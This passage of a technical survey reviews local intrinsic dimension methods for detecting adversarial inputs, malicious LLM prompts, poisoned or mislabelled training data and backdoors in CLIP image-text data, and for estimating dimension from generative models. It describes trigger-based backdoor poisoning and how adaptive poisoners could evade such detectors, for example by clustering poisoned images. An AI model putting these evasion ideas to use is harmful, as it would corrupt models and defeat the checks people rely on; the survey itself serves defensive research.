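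Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, returned to the cloud of points within a single prompt, but used the language model's own activations. Each token (a word or part of a word) is a point, and the method estimates one dimension for the whole cloud at every layer, rather than the LID of a prompt among other prompts. Averaging over hundreds of tokens makes the estimate steadier than one for a single point, but requires long prompts. For their geometric analysis, they used the first 1,024 tokens of each text, which also kept length from influencing the result.

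Shuffling the tokens of a text raised its dimension. The dimension also correlated strongly with the model's average surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that come next. A simple linear classifier that used the dimension at every layer distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90% to 95% accuracy, better than two widely used safety filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty at each layer performed about as well, so the dimension may work largely because malicious and harmless prompts differ in how predictable they are. The accuracy figures come from fixed collections of prompts, so they don't measure how well the classifier would resist someone who adjusts a prompt until it passes.

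Yung and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues that used token-level LID to judge whether model-generated text is truthful, a task less closely related to detecting attacks.

### Dimension of gradients

*GradID* measures dimension from an image's gradients instead of its activations. It computes how the network's error would change with each weight in the last layer, which gives one long vector per image. The paper predicts a lower dimension for adversarial images, supposedly because they lie in narrow valleys of the error surface, where the weights can respond in only a few ways.

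To judge a single image, the method adds its gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images (50 in one experiment) and estimates the set's dimension again. It flags the image if the result is unusually low or high. On CIFAR-10 it detected between 92.7% and 100% of adversarial images from five attacks, and on MS COCO photographs between 85.4% and 95.3%.

These detection rates come with a false-alarm rate of about 20%, because the thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean images. The comparison with other detectors gives only detection rates, not false-alarm rates.

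A more basic problem is that the method, as written, uses the true label of the image under test, because it computes the gradient of the error relative to that label. For the weights of the last layer, this gradient is the image's activations multiplied by the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. If a clean image gets a probability of 99% for its true class and 1% for another, the difference is 0.01 for each of these classes. If an attack reverses the two probabilities, the difference is 0.99 for each, so the gradient is about 100 times as long for activations of the same size.

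The detector can thus succeed by detecting the network's error, which anyone who knows the true label could find by comparing that label with the prediction. A deployed detector would have to use the predicted label instead, and the attacked image in this example would then have a gradient as short as the clean one's. The reported rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on unlabelled images.

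The paper also considers a setting where labels are available, in which several participants train a shared model and send their gradients to a server. In a simulation with one honest participant and four that used adversarial images, the dimension of each batch of gradients identified the attackers with over 95% accuracy on photographs of house numbers. The paper lists its focus on non-adaptive attacks as a limitation and leaves attacks designed to evade the detector to future work.

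### A detector that faced an adaptive attack

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested their detector against attackers who knew how it worked. Their detector doesn't measure dimension, but they compared it with the 2018 LID detector. On CIFAR-10, LID had an AUC of only 56.3% against AutoAttack, even after training on that attack. Lorenz and colleagues had reported 96.7% with a different network and selection of layers. On ImageNet, LID scored 98.1% against PGD when trained on PGD and 52.6% when not. Its 58.8% against Carlini–Wagner is close to the 62.0% in the multiLID paper. LID's performance evidently depends heavily on the network, the layers and the attacks used in training.

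Yun and colleagues' own detector is based on the observation that an attack's effect often grows suddenly at one or a few layers, while the effects of harmless changes such as cropping are spread more evenly across layers. Small additional networks are trained only on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The reconstruction errors are similar across layers for a clean image, but one or a few are often much larger for an adversarial image. A second score measures how much the network's output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

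Against oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUC of 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack. The adaptive attack, which used knowledge of the detector, tried to cause a wrong label and lower the detector's score while changing each pixel by at most 8/255. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it failed to change the label or triggered the detector on only 21% to 23% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly.

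The attacker's two goals did conflict. At 99.8% of the images tested, the change that would best fool the classifier pointed partly against the change that would best reduce the reconstruction errors. The 2018 detector was easier to evade, since high-confidence images could pass it without any attempt to lower their LID. When Yun and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the share of safe images rose to over 93% at the same false-positive rate. The detection method was the same, so the increase came from the classifier being harder to fool.

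## Finding poisoned and mislabelled training data

The detectors described so far check inputs as they reach a finished model. Someone cleaning a training set has three advantages. The whole set is available in advance, so there is time to compare its points with each other. Each point has a label, which is suspect if it doesn't fit the points around it. Many training methods can also give a doubtful point less weight instead of removing it, so a false alarm does less harm.

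The disadvantage is that a poisoned point's nearest neighbours may also be poisoned, and this becomes more likely as the attacker adds more poisoned points.

### Neighbours with the same label

Flipping a point's label doesn't move the point, so its ordinary LID estimate stays the same. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore define three versions of LID that depend on the labels:

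- In-class LID uses only the distances to points with the same label.
- Out-class LID uses only the distances to points with the opposite label.
- Cross-class LID is the in-class value divided by the out-class value.

Suppose a point has label A. Its four nearest A points are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its four nearest B points are at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10. With *k* = 4, the maximum-likelihood formula gives an ordinary LID of 1.7, an in-class value of 1.7 and an out-class value of 10.5. If an attacker changes the label to B, the ordinary value stays at 1.7, but the in-class value rises to 10.5 and the cross-class value rises from 0.16 to 6.2. The in-class value is now high because the B points are all far from the point and so at similar distances from it, like the neighbours of a point high above a surface.

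A second flip can hide the first. If the attacker also flips the A point at distance 1, the four nearest B points are at 1, 8, 9 and 9.5. The in-class value drops to 1.6, slightly below what it was before the attack.

### Weights for a support vector machine

Weerasinghe and colleagues used cross-class LID to protect support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with the widest margin it can, subject to a penalty for each training point that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Their defence reduces the penalty for suspicious points, in four steps:

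1. Estimate how cross-class values are distributed among benign points and among attacked points, separately for each class.
2. For each training point, divide the benign density at its value by the attacked density. A low ratio is suspicious.
3. Cap the ratios and rescale them to run from 0.1 to 1.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the results and read each point's weight off it.

The curve is

weight = 0.55 − 0.45 × tanh(*az* − *b*)

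where *z* is the point's cross-class value and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the most suspicious points keep about a tenth of their normal penalty. None gets a weight of zero, which would remove it from training altogether.

The defence also replaces the ordinary distance Δ with exp(*γ*Δ²) − 1, which gives a measure called K-LID. The new distance always rises with the old one, so every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order, although the paper describes K-LID as measuring LID in the transformed space where an SVM can separate the classes. For very close neighbours, K-LID is half the ordinary LID. The benefit must come from stretching the larger distances, which the defender controls by tuning *γ* to separate benign from attacked points.

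The experiments used six small datasets with 364 to 1,500 training points each. Five attacks flipped the labels of points chosen at random, nearest the decision boundary, farthest from it, or by one of two searches for the most damaging flips (alfa and alfa-tilt). Three other attacks altered the features. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over poisoning rates from 0% to 30% and over the six datasets. The last column is for the least-squares SVM, an older variant that spreads influence over all training points without identifying bad ones.

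| Attack | No defence | K-LID weights | Least-squares SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.8 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| Flips nearest the boundary | 20.3 | 17.9 | 20.7 |
| Flips farthest from it | 31.3 | 26.6 | 28.0 |
| alfa | 31.4 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| alfa-tilt | 33.5 | 28.2 | 28.6 |
| Features, gradient attack (PA) | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| Features, moved towards benign points (RA) | 18.6 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
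| Features, changed one at a time (CG) | 18.2 | 15.9 | 16.9 |

The weights helped against every attack, by about 3 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely. On MNIST, flipping labels far from the boundary led to an error of 12.9% without the weights and 3.1% with them. On simulated radio data under alfa-tilt, the error was 37.7% with K-LID weights and 22.8% with the least-squares SVM.

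The comparison also gives K-LID an unfair advantage, because the defence took its two distributions from points already known to be benign or attacked. A real defender wouldn't know which points were which. The paper suggests simulating an attack or asking an expert to check a sample, but the reported errors don't measure how well the weights would work with either substitute.

The attackers knew the training data and the SVM's settings but not the defence. Weerasinghe and colleagues leave attacks that take K-LID into account to future work. The defence did relatively poorly at a flip rate of 30%. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that flipped points at that rate had other flipped points among their neighbours, as in the example with two flips.

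### Poisoned regression data

A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, so a point has no opposite class to compare it with. One alternative is to compare the point's LID with that of its neighbours, as IDOS does for outliers. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) calls its version of this comparison N-LID.

*Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary LID, but only on points that matter to the model. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and adds poisoned points that start as copies of benign ones. The attacker moves each copy step by step, up to a set distance, in the direction that most increases the model's error on a validation set.

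If 10% of the data are poisoned, the LID values of the benign points largely drown out those of the poisoned ones. The defence therefore repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate how strongly a small change to each training point would affect the validation error, and keep the most influential points. Poisoned points make up a larger share of these than of the whole set.
2. Fit two bell curves to the logarithms of these points' LID estimates. Add points that probably belong to the poisoned curve, the one with higher values, to a list of suspects.
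3. Give all suspects the same low weight, retrain the model, and measure its validation error.

At the end, the defender keeps the model with the lowest validation error. This requires a validation set that the attacker hasn't tampered with but, unlike the SVM defence, no examples of poisoned points.

By the 80th round, the list contained more than half of the poisoned points on all three test datasets, along with a smaller share of the benign ones. Removing the listed points made the predictions worse overall, so the method reduces their weight instead. The same problem may explain why TRIM, an earlier defence that trains only on the points with the smallest errors, usually did worse than no defence.

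When 10% of the data were poisoned and no defence was used, the mean squared error rose by 7.4% on data about household appliances, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease. With BIG-LID, it rose by less than 5% on the first two datasets even when 6% of the data were poisoned.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested a poisoner who knew about the defence. This attack maximized

validation error − *a* × (sum of the poisoned points' LID estimates)

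where *a* sets the importance of keeping LID low. At 10% poisoning, it raised the error by less than 1%, compared with 7% to 29% for the original attack. The paper concludes that BIG-LID makes adaptive attacks impractical and cites Athalye and colleagues in support. But Athalye and colleagues blamed the similar failure of the 2018 adaptive attack on a poor search, and this attack follows the same kind of misleading gradient. An attacker can also set *a* to zero and get the original attack back, so a version that does less damage can't establish the worst case. One that tried out many small moves and kept the damaging ones with normal LID estimates would be a harder test.

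### The turn in a network's training

Many labels are wrong by accident. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) used LID to decide when training should stop relying on the given labels. They tracked the average LID estimate in the second-to-last layer during training, using 20 neighbours from batches of 128 images.

With correct labels, average LID fell and then levelled off while test accuracy rose. With 40% wrong labels, average LID fell and then rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell. The paper's explanation is that the network first learns patterns that many images share and later fits the wrong labels one by one. To fit a cat labelled "dog", the network has to move the image among the dogs, where it is an outlier and raises the LID around it.

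The method, D2L, detects the turn when the average is more than two standard deviations above its mean over a window of preceding epochs (passes through the training data). It then restores the network from the epoch before and continues training with mixed labels:

new label = *α* × given label + (1 − *α*) × the network's prediction

*α* = exp(−(*i*/*T*) × current LID / lowest earlier LID)

Here *i* is the current epoch and *T* is the total number of epochs. Halfway through training, *α* is 0.61 if LID is at its previous minimum and 0.47 if it is 50% higher. By the last epoch, *α* is 0.37 even if LID hasn't risen. Much of the shift towards the network's own predictions therefore comes from the increasing epoch number, and the experiments don't test the same schedule without LID.

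The table gives test accuracy in percent with 40% and 60% of the labels replaced at random. "Forward" is an earlier method that corrects the network's predictions using how often each label is mistaken for another.

| Dataset | Ordinary, 40% | Forward, 40% | D2L, 40% | Ordinary, 60% | Forward, 60% | D2L, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.5 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 45.5 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| SVHN | 62.9 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 38.5 | 62.6 | 80.9 |
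| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 30.1 | 41.2 | 42.3 |

With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 88.0% with ordinary training to 98.8% with D2L on MNIST, and from 81.5% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. D2L beat ordinary training by a wide margin when many labels were wrong, but on the two CIFAR datasets it beat Forward by only about a percentage point or less at the noise rates in the table.

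D2L is now mainly of historical interest. It uses one *α* for every label, right or wrong, so it doesn't identify which examples are mislabelled. *CoLafier* (2024) uses LID to guide the purification of the labels. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) attributes the later rise in LID to poorly regularized networks, those with too little constraint on fitting individual examples, so the turn may also depend on how the network is trained. D2L was tested only on random label errors, which are easier to cope with than flips chosen by an attacker.

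### Backdoors in image–text data

Large collections of images and captions from the web have no class labels, so in-class and out-class LID cannot be computed. These collections are also easy to poison. The widely used method CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an image and its caption are close together in a shared space. For example, an attacker can add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some images and give them captions about bananas. The trained model then recognizes any image with the trigger as a banana. Poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough to create such a backdoor.

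Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for poisoned images in CC3M, a web collection from which they could still obtain 2.3 million image-text pairs. They trained CLIP on the poisoned data, then scored each image using its 16 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. They compared four scores: LID, the distance to the 16th neighbour, the simplified local outlier factor, and DAO, which corrects that factor using the neighbours' LIDs. The table gives AUCs in percent for one trigger, a small patch.

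| Poisoned share | Distance | Simplified factor | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 0.1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 1.2 |

When the poisoning rate is 0.01%, poisoned images have unusually high LID estimates, but at 1% nearly all of them have lower estimates than clean images. At the higher rate, a defender who removed the points with the highest LID would remove clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

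This is probably because poisoned images form a tight cluster far from everything else. A batch contains on average 0.2 poisoned images when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, 2 at 0.1% and 20 at 1%. A poisoned image alone in its batch has only distant neighbours at similar distances, which gives a high dimensionality estimate. One other poisoned image at a tenth of the distance would lower an estimate of 10 to about 4. The distance to the 16th neighbour doesn't have this problem, because it stays large until the batch contains at least 16 other poisoned images. Even then, it may be larger than for clean images, because the cluster may be sparser than the clean data.

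Over ten attacks on a ResNet-50 image network, LID had an average AUC of 73%, while the other three scores each averaged more than 99%. With a vision transformer, the averages were 53% for LID, 92.5% for the plain distance, 92.4% for the simplified factor and 91.5% for DAO. The poisoned images are detectable because they are isolated, and DAO's correction for dimension brought no benefit here, although DAO is better founded in theory.

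Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two attacks still worked 10% to 15% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this filter discards about 1,000 clean pairs for every poisoned one. This loss is acceptable because the collection contains a lot of junk, including placeholders for images that are no longer available.

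The filter also found a probable backdoor that nobody had planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from them that fooled their own model on 92% of test images and a publicly released model on 99%. With an ordinary target, a great white shark, the same procedure succeeded only 45% and 13% of the time, respectively.

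They also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and added the poisoned images' outlier scores to the training objective to keep them low, but detection got no worse. This attacker controlled the training, though, and someone who only plants images on the web would not. A more realistic poisoner could add enough images to fill each other's neighbourhoods, as in the last row of the table. Using 256 neighbours brings DAO back to 99.98% in that case, and poisoning that much of a web collection would be very expensive. Against LID, the poisoner would need far fewer images, since detection with the patch trigger was already poor at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

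## Reading local dimension off a generative model

A nearest-neighbour estimate is noisy and easy to poison because it uses only about 20 distances. A generative model learns from the whole dataset. If thousands of handwritten digits in the training set lean left or right, the model can apply that pattern to a new digit, even one whose nearest neighbours are all upright. A model-based estimate takes the dimension from such a model and needs no distances to training examples.

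A model-based estimate describes the manifold that the model has learned, whereas a neighbour estimate describes the data. If the model fits the data badly, its estimate can be accurate for the learned manifold but wrong for the data. This is not a problem for someone studying how a model handles a particular training example, but it is for someone who wants to know how many ways a photograph can vary.

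### How noise reveals the dimension

Suppose the data lie on a *d*-dimensional surface in a space of *D* dimensions. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation *δ* to every coordinate spreads the data off the surface, so the noised data have a density everywhere in the space. The density at a point *x* on the surface then depends on *δ* in a way that reveals *d*.

The simplest case is a flat surface with uniform data. Noise along the surface changes nothing, because as many points arrive at any spot as leave it. Noise in the other *D* − *d* directions spreads the data over a layer whose thickness in each direction is proportional to *δ*. The density at *x* is therefore proportional to 1/*δ*^(*D* − *d*), which gives

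log density at *x* = (*d* − *D*) log *δ* + constant

*LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this in the plane, where *D* is 2. If the data fill a square, doubling the noise leaves the density at the centre unchanged. If they lie on a line segment, the density halves, and if they are all at one point, it falls to a quarter. The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 0, −1 and −2. Adding *D* to each gives the dimensions 2, 1 and 0.

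The paper proves a version for curved surfaces. If the density on the surface stays above some positive minimum near *x*, the "constant" may vary with *δ* but stays bounded as *δ* shrinks, so the slope is close to *d* − *D* over a wide enough range of small *δ*.

Without the positive minimum, the relation can give something other than the surface's dimension. On the line with density proportional to |*x*|, the blurred density at the origin is proportional to *δ*. The slope is 1, so the estimate is 2, which is also the LID at that point. More generally, wherever *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*ᵐ, the relation gives *m*. Methods based on blurring and on neighbour distances therefore estimate the same limit, at least where the power law holds.

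LIDL, the method in the paper, estimates the slope in four steps:

1. Choose several noise sizes *δ*.
2. For each size, add that much noise to the whole dataset and train a separate normalizing flow on the result.
3. Compute the log density of *x* under each flow.
4. Fit a straight line to these values against log *δ*, and add *D* to its slope.

If every flow overstates the log density by the same amount, the slope stays the same. Errors that differ between flows can change the slope, and because *D* is usually much larger than *d*, a small percentage error in the slope can be large compared with *d*. For an image of 784 pixels on a 20-dimensional manifold, the true slope is −764, so a 1% error in the slope moves the estimate of *d* by nearly 8.

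LIDL's average error was below 0.0001 on curved surfaces and on normally distributed data of up to 4,000 dimensions when it used exact densities instead of trained flows. When it used flows trained on 10,000 points, its estimates for uniform and normal data were mostly within 5% of the true dimension. Most competing methods failed above 100 dimensions.

### One diffusion model instead of several flows

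A single diffusion model can replace all the flows because it already learns the data at many noise levels. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLIPD, a method for getting the slope directly from the diffusion model.

Noise spreads probability the way heat spreads through metal, so the blurred density *ρ* obeys the heat equation. As *δ*² grows, *ρ* changes at half the rate of its Laplacian, Δ*ρ*, which is the sum of its second derivatives in all *D* directions. On the logarithmic scale this becomes

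slope = *δ*² × Δ*ρ*/*ρ*

The diffusion model supplies the score function *s*, which is the gradient of log *ρ*. The gradient of *ρ* itself is therefore *ρs*. Differentiating once more gives Δ*ρ*/*ρ* as the trace of the Jacobian of *s* plus the squared length of *s*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each component of *s* with respect to each coordinate, and the trace is the sum of its diagonal. The estimate is then

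*D* + *δ*² × (trace of the score's Jacobian + squared length of the score)

Suppose all the data are at one point *x*. The blurred density is a Gaussian centred on *x*, so the score at *x* is 0. The score's Jacobian has −1/*δ*² in every diagonal entry, so its trace is −*D*/*δ*² and the estimate is *D* − *D* = 0, the correct dimension for a point.

Computing the exact trace takes *D* passes through the network, but a faster method estimates it by multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors. With 50 vectors, Kamkari and colleagues needed 0.13 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. They proved that the formula converges to the correct dimension on flat surfaces and conjectured that it also does so on curved ones.

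### What the model contributes

One can also write the estimate in terms of distances. If *r* is the distance from *x* to a data point, substituting the Gaussian blur into the formula gives

estimate = weighted average of *r*²/*δ*², with weights exp(−*r*²/(2*δ*²))

This average can't be negative, so any negative value from a trained network comes from an error in the network or in the calculation of the trace.

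The formula also shows why a model is necessary, since averaging over the training images themselves would not give a useful estimate. Suppose *δ* is 0.1 and the training image nearest to a new CIFAR-10 image is 6 away. Every *r*²/*δ*² is then at least 3,600, which is more than the 3,072 coordinates of the space. For an image that is itself in the training set, the distance of 0 outweighs all the others and the estimate is close to 0. Neither value measures how photographs vary. A model makes the estimate useful by filling the gaps between the training images, though two models can fill them differently.

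If the model fills the gaps between data points well, *δ* can be much smaller than the distance to any neighbour. In the bagging experiments, neighbour-based estimates of the dimension of a 20-dimensional cube were about 4 too low. With the exact density and *δ* at 1% of the cube's side, the formula's estimate is only about 0.2 too low on average.

The estimate is also local, because the weights fall off quickly. On a *d*-dimensional surface, the data that matter are typically about *δ*√*d* from *x*. *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* (Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with two methods by Horvat and Pfister, which measure how much a model has to stretch space to turn noise into data. If someone adds 10,000 points far from *x*, the model has to stretch space differently to make room for them, which can change the result at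 *x* even though the data around it are the same.

### Points off the manifold

An altered image may lie off the manifold, and the formula gives a definite answer there. Take a point at height *h* above a flat *d*-dimensional surface with uniform data. The score points straight down with length *h*/*δ*², and the trace is −(*D* − *d*)/*δ*². The estimate is therefore

*d* + *h*²/*δ*²

The Laplacian that Tempczyk and colleagues derive contains the same height term, but the term vanishes in their examples because they place the point on the surface.

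Height therefore inflates this estimate, as it does a neighbour estimate. The effect here depends on how *h* compares with *δ*, which the user chooses, whereas for a neighbour estimate it depends on how *h* compares with the distance to the farthest neighbour, which is large in pixel space. The Opt attack moved CIFAR-10 images by 0.37 on average. If the whole move is perpendicular to the surface, it raises the estimate by 0.14 at *δ* = 1, by 14 at *δ* = 0.1 and by 1,369 at *δ* = 0.01. As *δ* tends to 0, the estimate grows without limit, which agrees with the earlier result that an off-manifold point has no LID.

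This sensitivity would not separate attacks from random noise, because random noise is also almost entirely perpendicular to the surface. An image with independent noise of size *δ* in every coordinate has a squared height above the surface of about (*D* − *d*)*δ*², so its estimated dimension is about *D*, whatever the image shows.

This calculation also points to a weakness of the formula. FLIPD evaluates the network at the clean image, but at noise level *δ* the network trains on images that contain that much noise, so almost none of its training examples at that level are near the clean image. With *δ* = 0.1, a noised CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.5 away from the original.

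### Counting directions instead of adding them up

FLIPD sums contributions from all *D* directions, so small errors in many of them can add up to a large one. Two other methods try to decide, for each direction, whether the data extend along it.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use the fact that the score near the manifold points back towards it. They prove that, as the noise shrinks, the score at a nearby point aims directly at the closest point on the manifold. It is then perpendicular to the surface. To estimate the dimension at *x*, their method does the following:

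1. Make 4*D* copies of *x*, each with a little fresh noise.
2. Compute the score at each copy and collect the resulting vectors in a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of *D* perpendicular directions.
4. Sort the values by size and find the largest drop. The number of values below the drop is the estimate.

The vectors extend far in the *D* − *d* directions perpendicular to the surface and hardly at all in the *d* directions along it. Mathematicians call the collection of all perpendicular directions the normal bundle, and later papers use that name for the method.

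In tests in 100-dimensional space, the method gave estimates of 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it gave 1, while a method that fits flat subspaces gave 98. For more complicated data, Stanczuk and colleagues recommend estimating the dimension at several points and keeping the largest value. That works for finding the dimension of a dataset, but not for finding the local dimension at a single input.

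*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) looks at how sharply the log density curves. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and here it is the Jacobian of the score with the sign reversed. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature in *D* perpendicular directions. Along the surface, the curvature is close to 0. Perpendicular to it, the blurred density is a Gaussian of width *δ*, so the curvature is close to 1/*δ*². The method passes each eigenvalue *λ* through a filter,

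1 / (1 + (|*λ*|/*κ*)⁴), with *κ* = 0.1/*δ*²

and adds up the results. A direction along the surface counts as nearly 1. A perpendicular direction counts as about 0.0001, so 3,000 of them together add only 0.3.

For a 20-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, if the network gets every perpendicular curvature wrong by 1%, the trace term in FLIPD shifts by about 30, which is more than the manifold's 20 dimensions. The same error changes the filtered sum by about 0.01.

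The method also avoids computing the full Hessian. It approximates the filtered sum by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector five times in succession and averaging over eight such vectors. This takes 40 multiplications, compared with 3,072 for an exact trace. On a benchmark with 784 dimensions, the method took about 1.2 seconds, or 0.5 seconds with only two multiplications per vector. FLIPD took about 120 seconds with the exact trace. With eight random vectors instead, FLIPD was about as fast as the new method, but its average error rose above 12.9.

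The gain in robustness makes altered inputs harder to detect. Above a flat surface, the curvature of the log density is the same at every height, so the Hessian method gives *d* however far the point is from the data. The normal-bundle method also gives *d* at small heights, because the scores still lie in the same perpendicular directions. At large heights, one singular value is much larger than the rest, so the largest drop comes right after it and the method returns *D* − 1. For a point well off the manifold, the three methods can therefore give three different answers even with a perfect model.

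### Accuracy when the dimension is known

Kamkari and colleagues built test sets from flat pieces of known dimension, and curved versions of them, in spaces of up to 1,000 dimensions. For LIDL, they trained eight flows with noise between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the average absolute error for individual points. "Drop" is the normal-bundle method's original rule for counting singular values, and "plateau" is Kamkari and colleagues' replacement for it. The last column shows local principal component analysis, which uses each point's neighbours.

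| Data | FLIPD | LIDL | Normal bundle, drop | Normal bundle, plateau | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 10, 25 and 50 in 100 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 58.0 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Curved, 10, 25 and 50 in 100 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 74.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Flat, 10, 80 and 200 in 800 | 14.3 | 120.7 | 715.3 | 18.8 | 0.004 |
| Curved, 500 in 1,000 | 21.8 | 341.3 | 500.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 |
| Flat, 900 in 1,000 | 12.8 | 24.9 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 219.1 |

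The two normal-bundle columns use the same network and the same kind of score matrix. In the first row, changing only the counting rule reduces the error from 58 to 0.9. With the original rule, a few very large singular values often produced the largest drop, so the estimate came out close to the ambient dimension.

Local PCA was almost exact on the flat pieces in 800 dimensions, where Kamkari and colleagues gave it 1,000 neighbours. That is enough for a flat piece of dimension 200 but not for one of dimension 900. Estimates from generative models are therefore not always better than estimates from neighbours, even in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

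FLIPD also ranked the points perfectly on all 11 mixtures, always giving higher estimates to points from a higher-dimensional piece. Kamkari and colleagues stress this result because many uses need only the ranking. But in their results, the ordinary maximum-likelihood formula, applied to neighbour distances, also scored 1.000 on ten of the mixtures and 0.999 on the other, even though its estimates were much too low in high dimensions. The dimensions in these mixtures also differ by a factor of at least 2, so the test doesn't show whether either method could tell 20 dimensions from 22.

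The Hessian-filtering paper ran a similar benchmark with up to 3,072 dimensions and got much worse results for the older methods. Its version of LIDL used a diffusion model instead of flows.

| Data | FLIPD | LIDL | Normal bundle | Hessian filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 900 in 3,072 | 7.8 | 2,176 | 2,171 | 11.5 |
| Flat, 10, 80 and 200 in 1,024 | 86 | 478 | 529 | 3.5 |
| Curved, 10, 80 and 200 in 1,024 | 374 | 903 | 938 | 6.9 |
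| Curved, 10, 80 and 200 in 3,072 | 1,241 | 454 | 2,986 | 5.2 |

The normal-bundle error in the first row is exactly 3,071 − 900, so the method apparently returned *D* − 1 for every point. It might have done much better with the plateau rule.

FLIPD's results also need caution. Its error on flat pieces of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions was 14 in Kamkari and colleagues' test and 86 in this one, where the space was only slightly larger. Kamkari and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every unit can use every coordinate. The later paper arranged the coordinates in a grid and used a UNet, an image network that detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. The UNet was probably a poor fit, because the synthetic data have no such patterns. However, all the diffusion-based methods used the same networks, and FLIPD and the normal-bundle method were run at the noise level that suited them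 best. The Hessian method's advantage in this test is therefore real, but part of it may disappear with a better network.

The Hessian method lost little accuracy when the network had less training data. Cutting the training set from 500,000 points to 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, raised the method's error from 3.5 to 4.2 on the flat pieces in 1,024 dimensions and from 6.9 to 7.5 on the curved ones. FLIPD was more accurate than the Hessian method on the 900-dimensional flat data and on one of three small shapes the paper embedded in the space of 784-pixel clothing images.

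### The noise level decides which directions count

Making *δ* as small as possible, which is ideal in theory, doesn't work in practice. Pixel values are whole numbers, so at a fine enough scale every dataset of images is a set of isolated points with dimension 0. The scores of diffusion models also become numerically unstable at very low noise.

At larger *δ*, the estimate ignores directions in which the data vary little. For normally distributed data, the formula from Tempczyk and colleagues implies that a direction with standard deviation *σ* adds

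*σ*²/(*σ*² + *δ*²)

to the estimate at the centre. A direction adds one half if *σ* equals *δ*, and only 1% if *δ* is ten times larger. This fits the rule of thumb in the LIDL paper that *δ* should be at least ten times the size of any measurement noise one wants to ignore.

The same property can make the estimates misleading. Tempczyk and colleagues applied LIDL to clothing images with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. At a noise level above 0.1, it estimated a dimension near 0 for a cluster of dark clothes. Dark clothes can vary in as many ways as light ones, but their pixel values change less. A detector that looks for unusually low dimension would have flagged them.

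Moderate noise can also raise the estimate. If the data lie on two parallel lines, the estimate on either line rises from 1 to as much as 1.56 when the lines are about 1.6*δ* apart. A point on the manifold but far from the bulk of the data also gets a high estimate. For normally distributed data on a line, with *δ* equal to 0.3 standard deviations, the estimate is 0.92 at the centre and 1.60 three standard deviations away.

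Kamkari and colleagues choose the noise level by plotting the FLIPD estimate against it. The plot often has a knee, a bend where the estimate settles near the true dimension, and a program can find it. On the curved pieces in 100 dimensions, choosing the noise level this way gave an error of 3.9, compared with 14.4 for a fixed noise level. A plot can have more than one knee. For points on the surface of a thin ring-shaped tube, FLIPD gives 2 at low noise and 1 at high noise, where the tube looks like a circle. Both answers are reasonable, so the user has to decide which scale matters.

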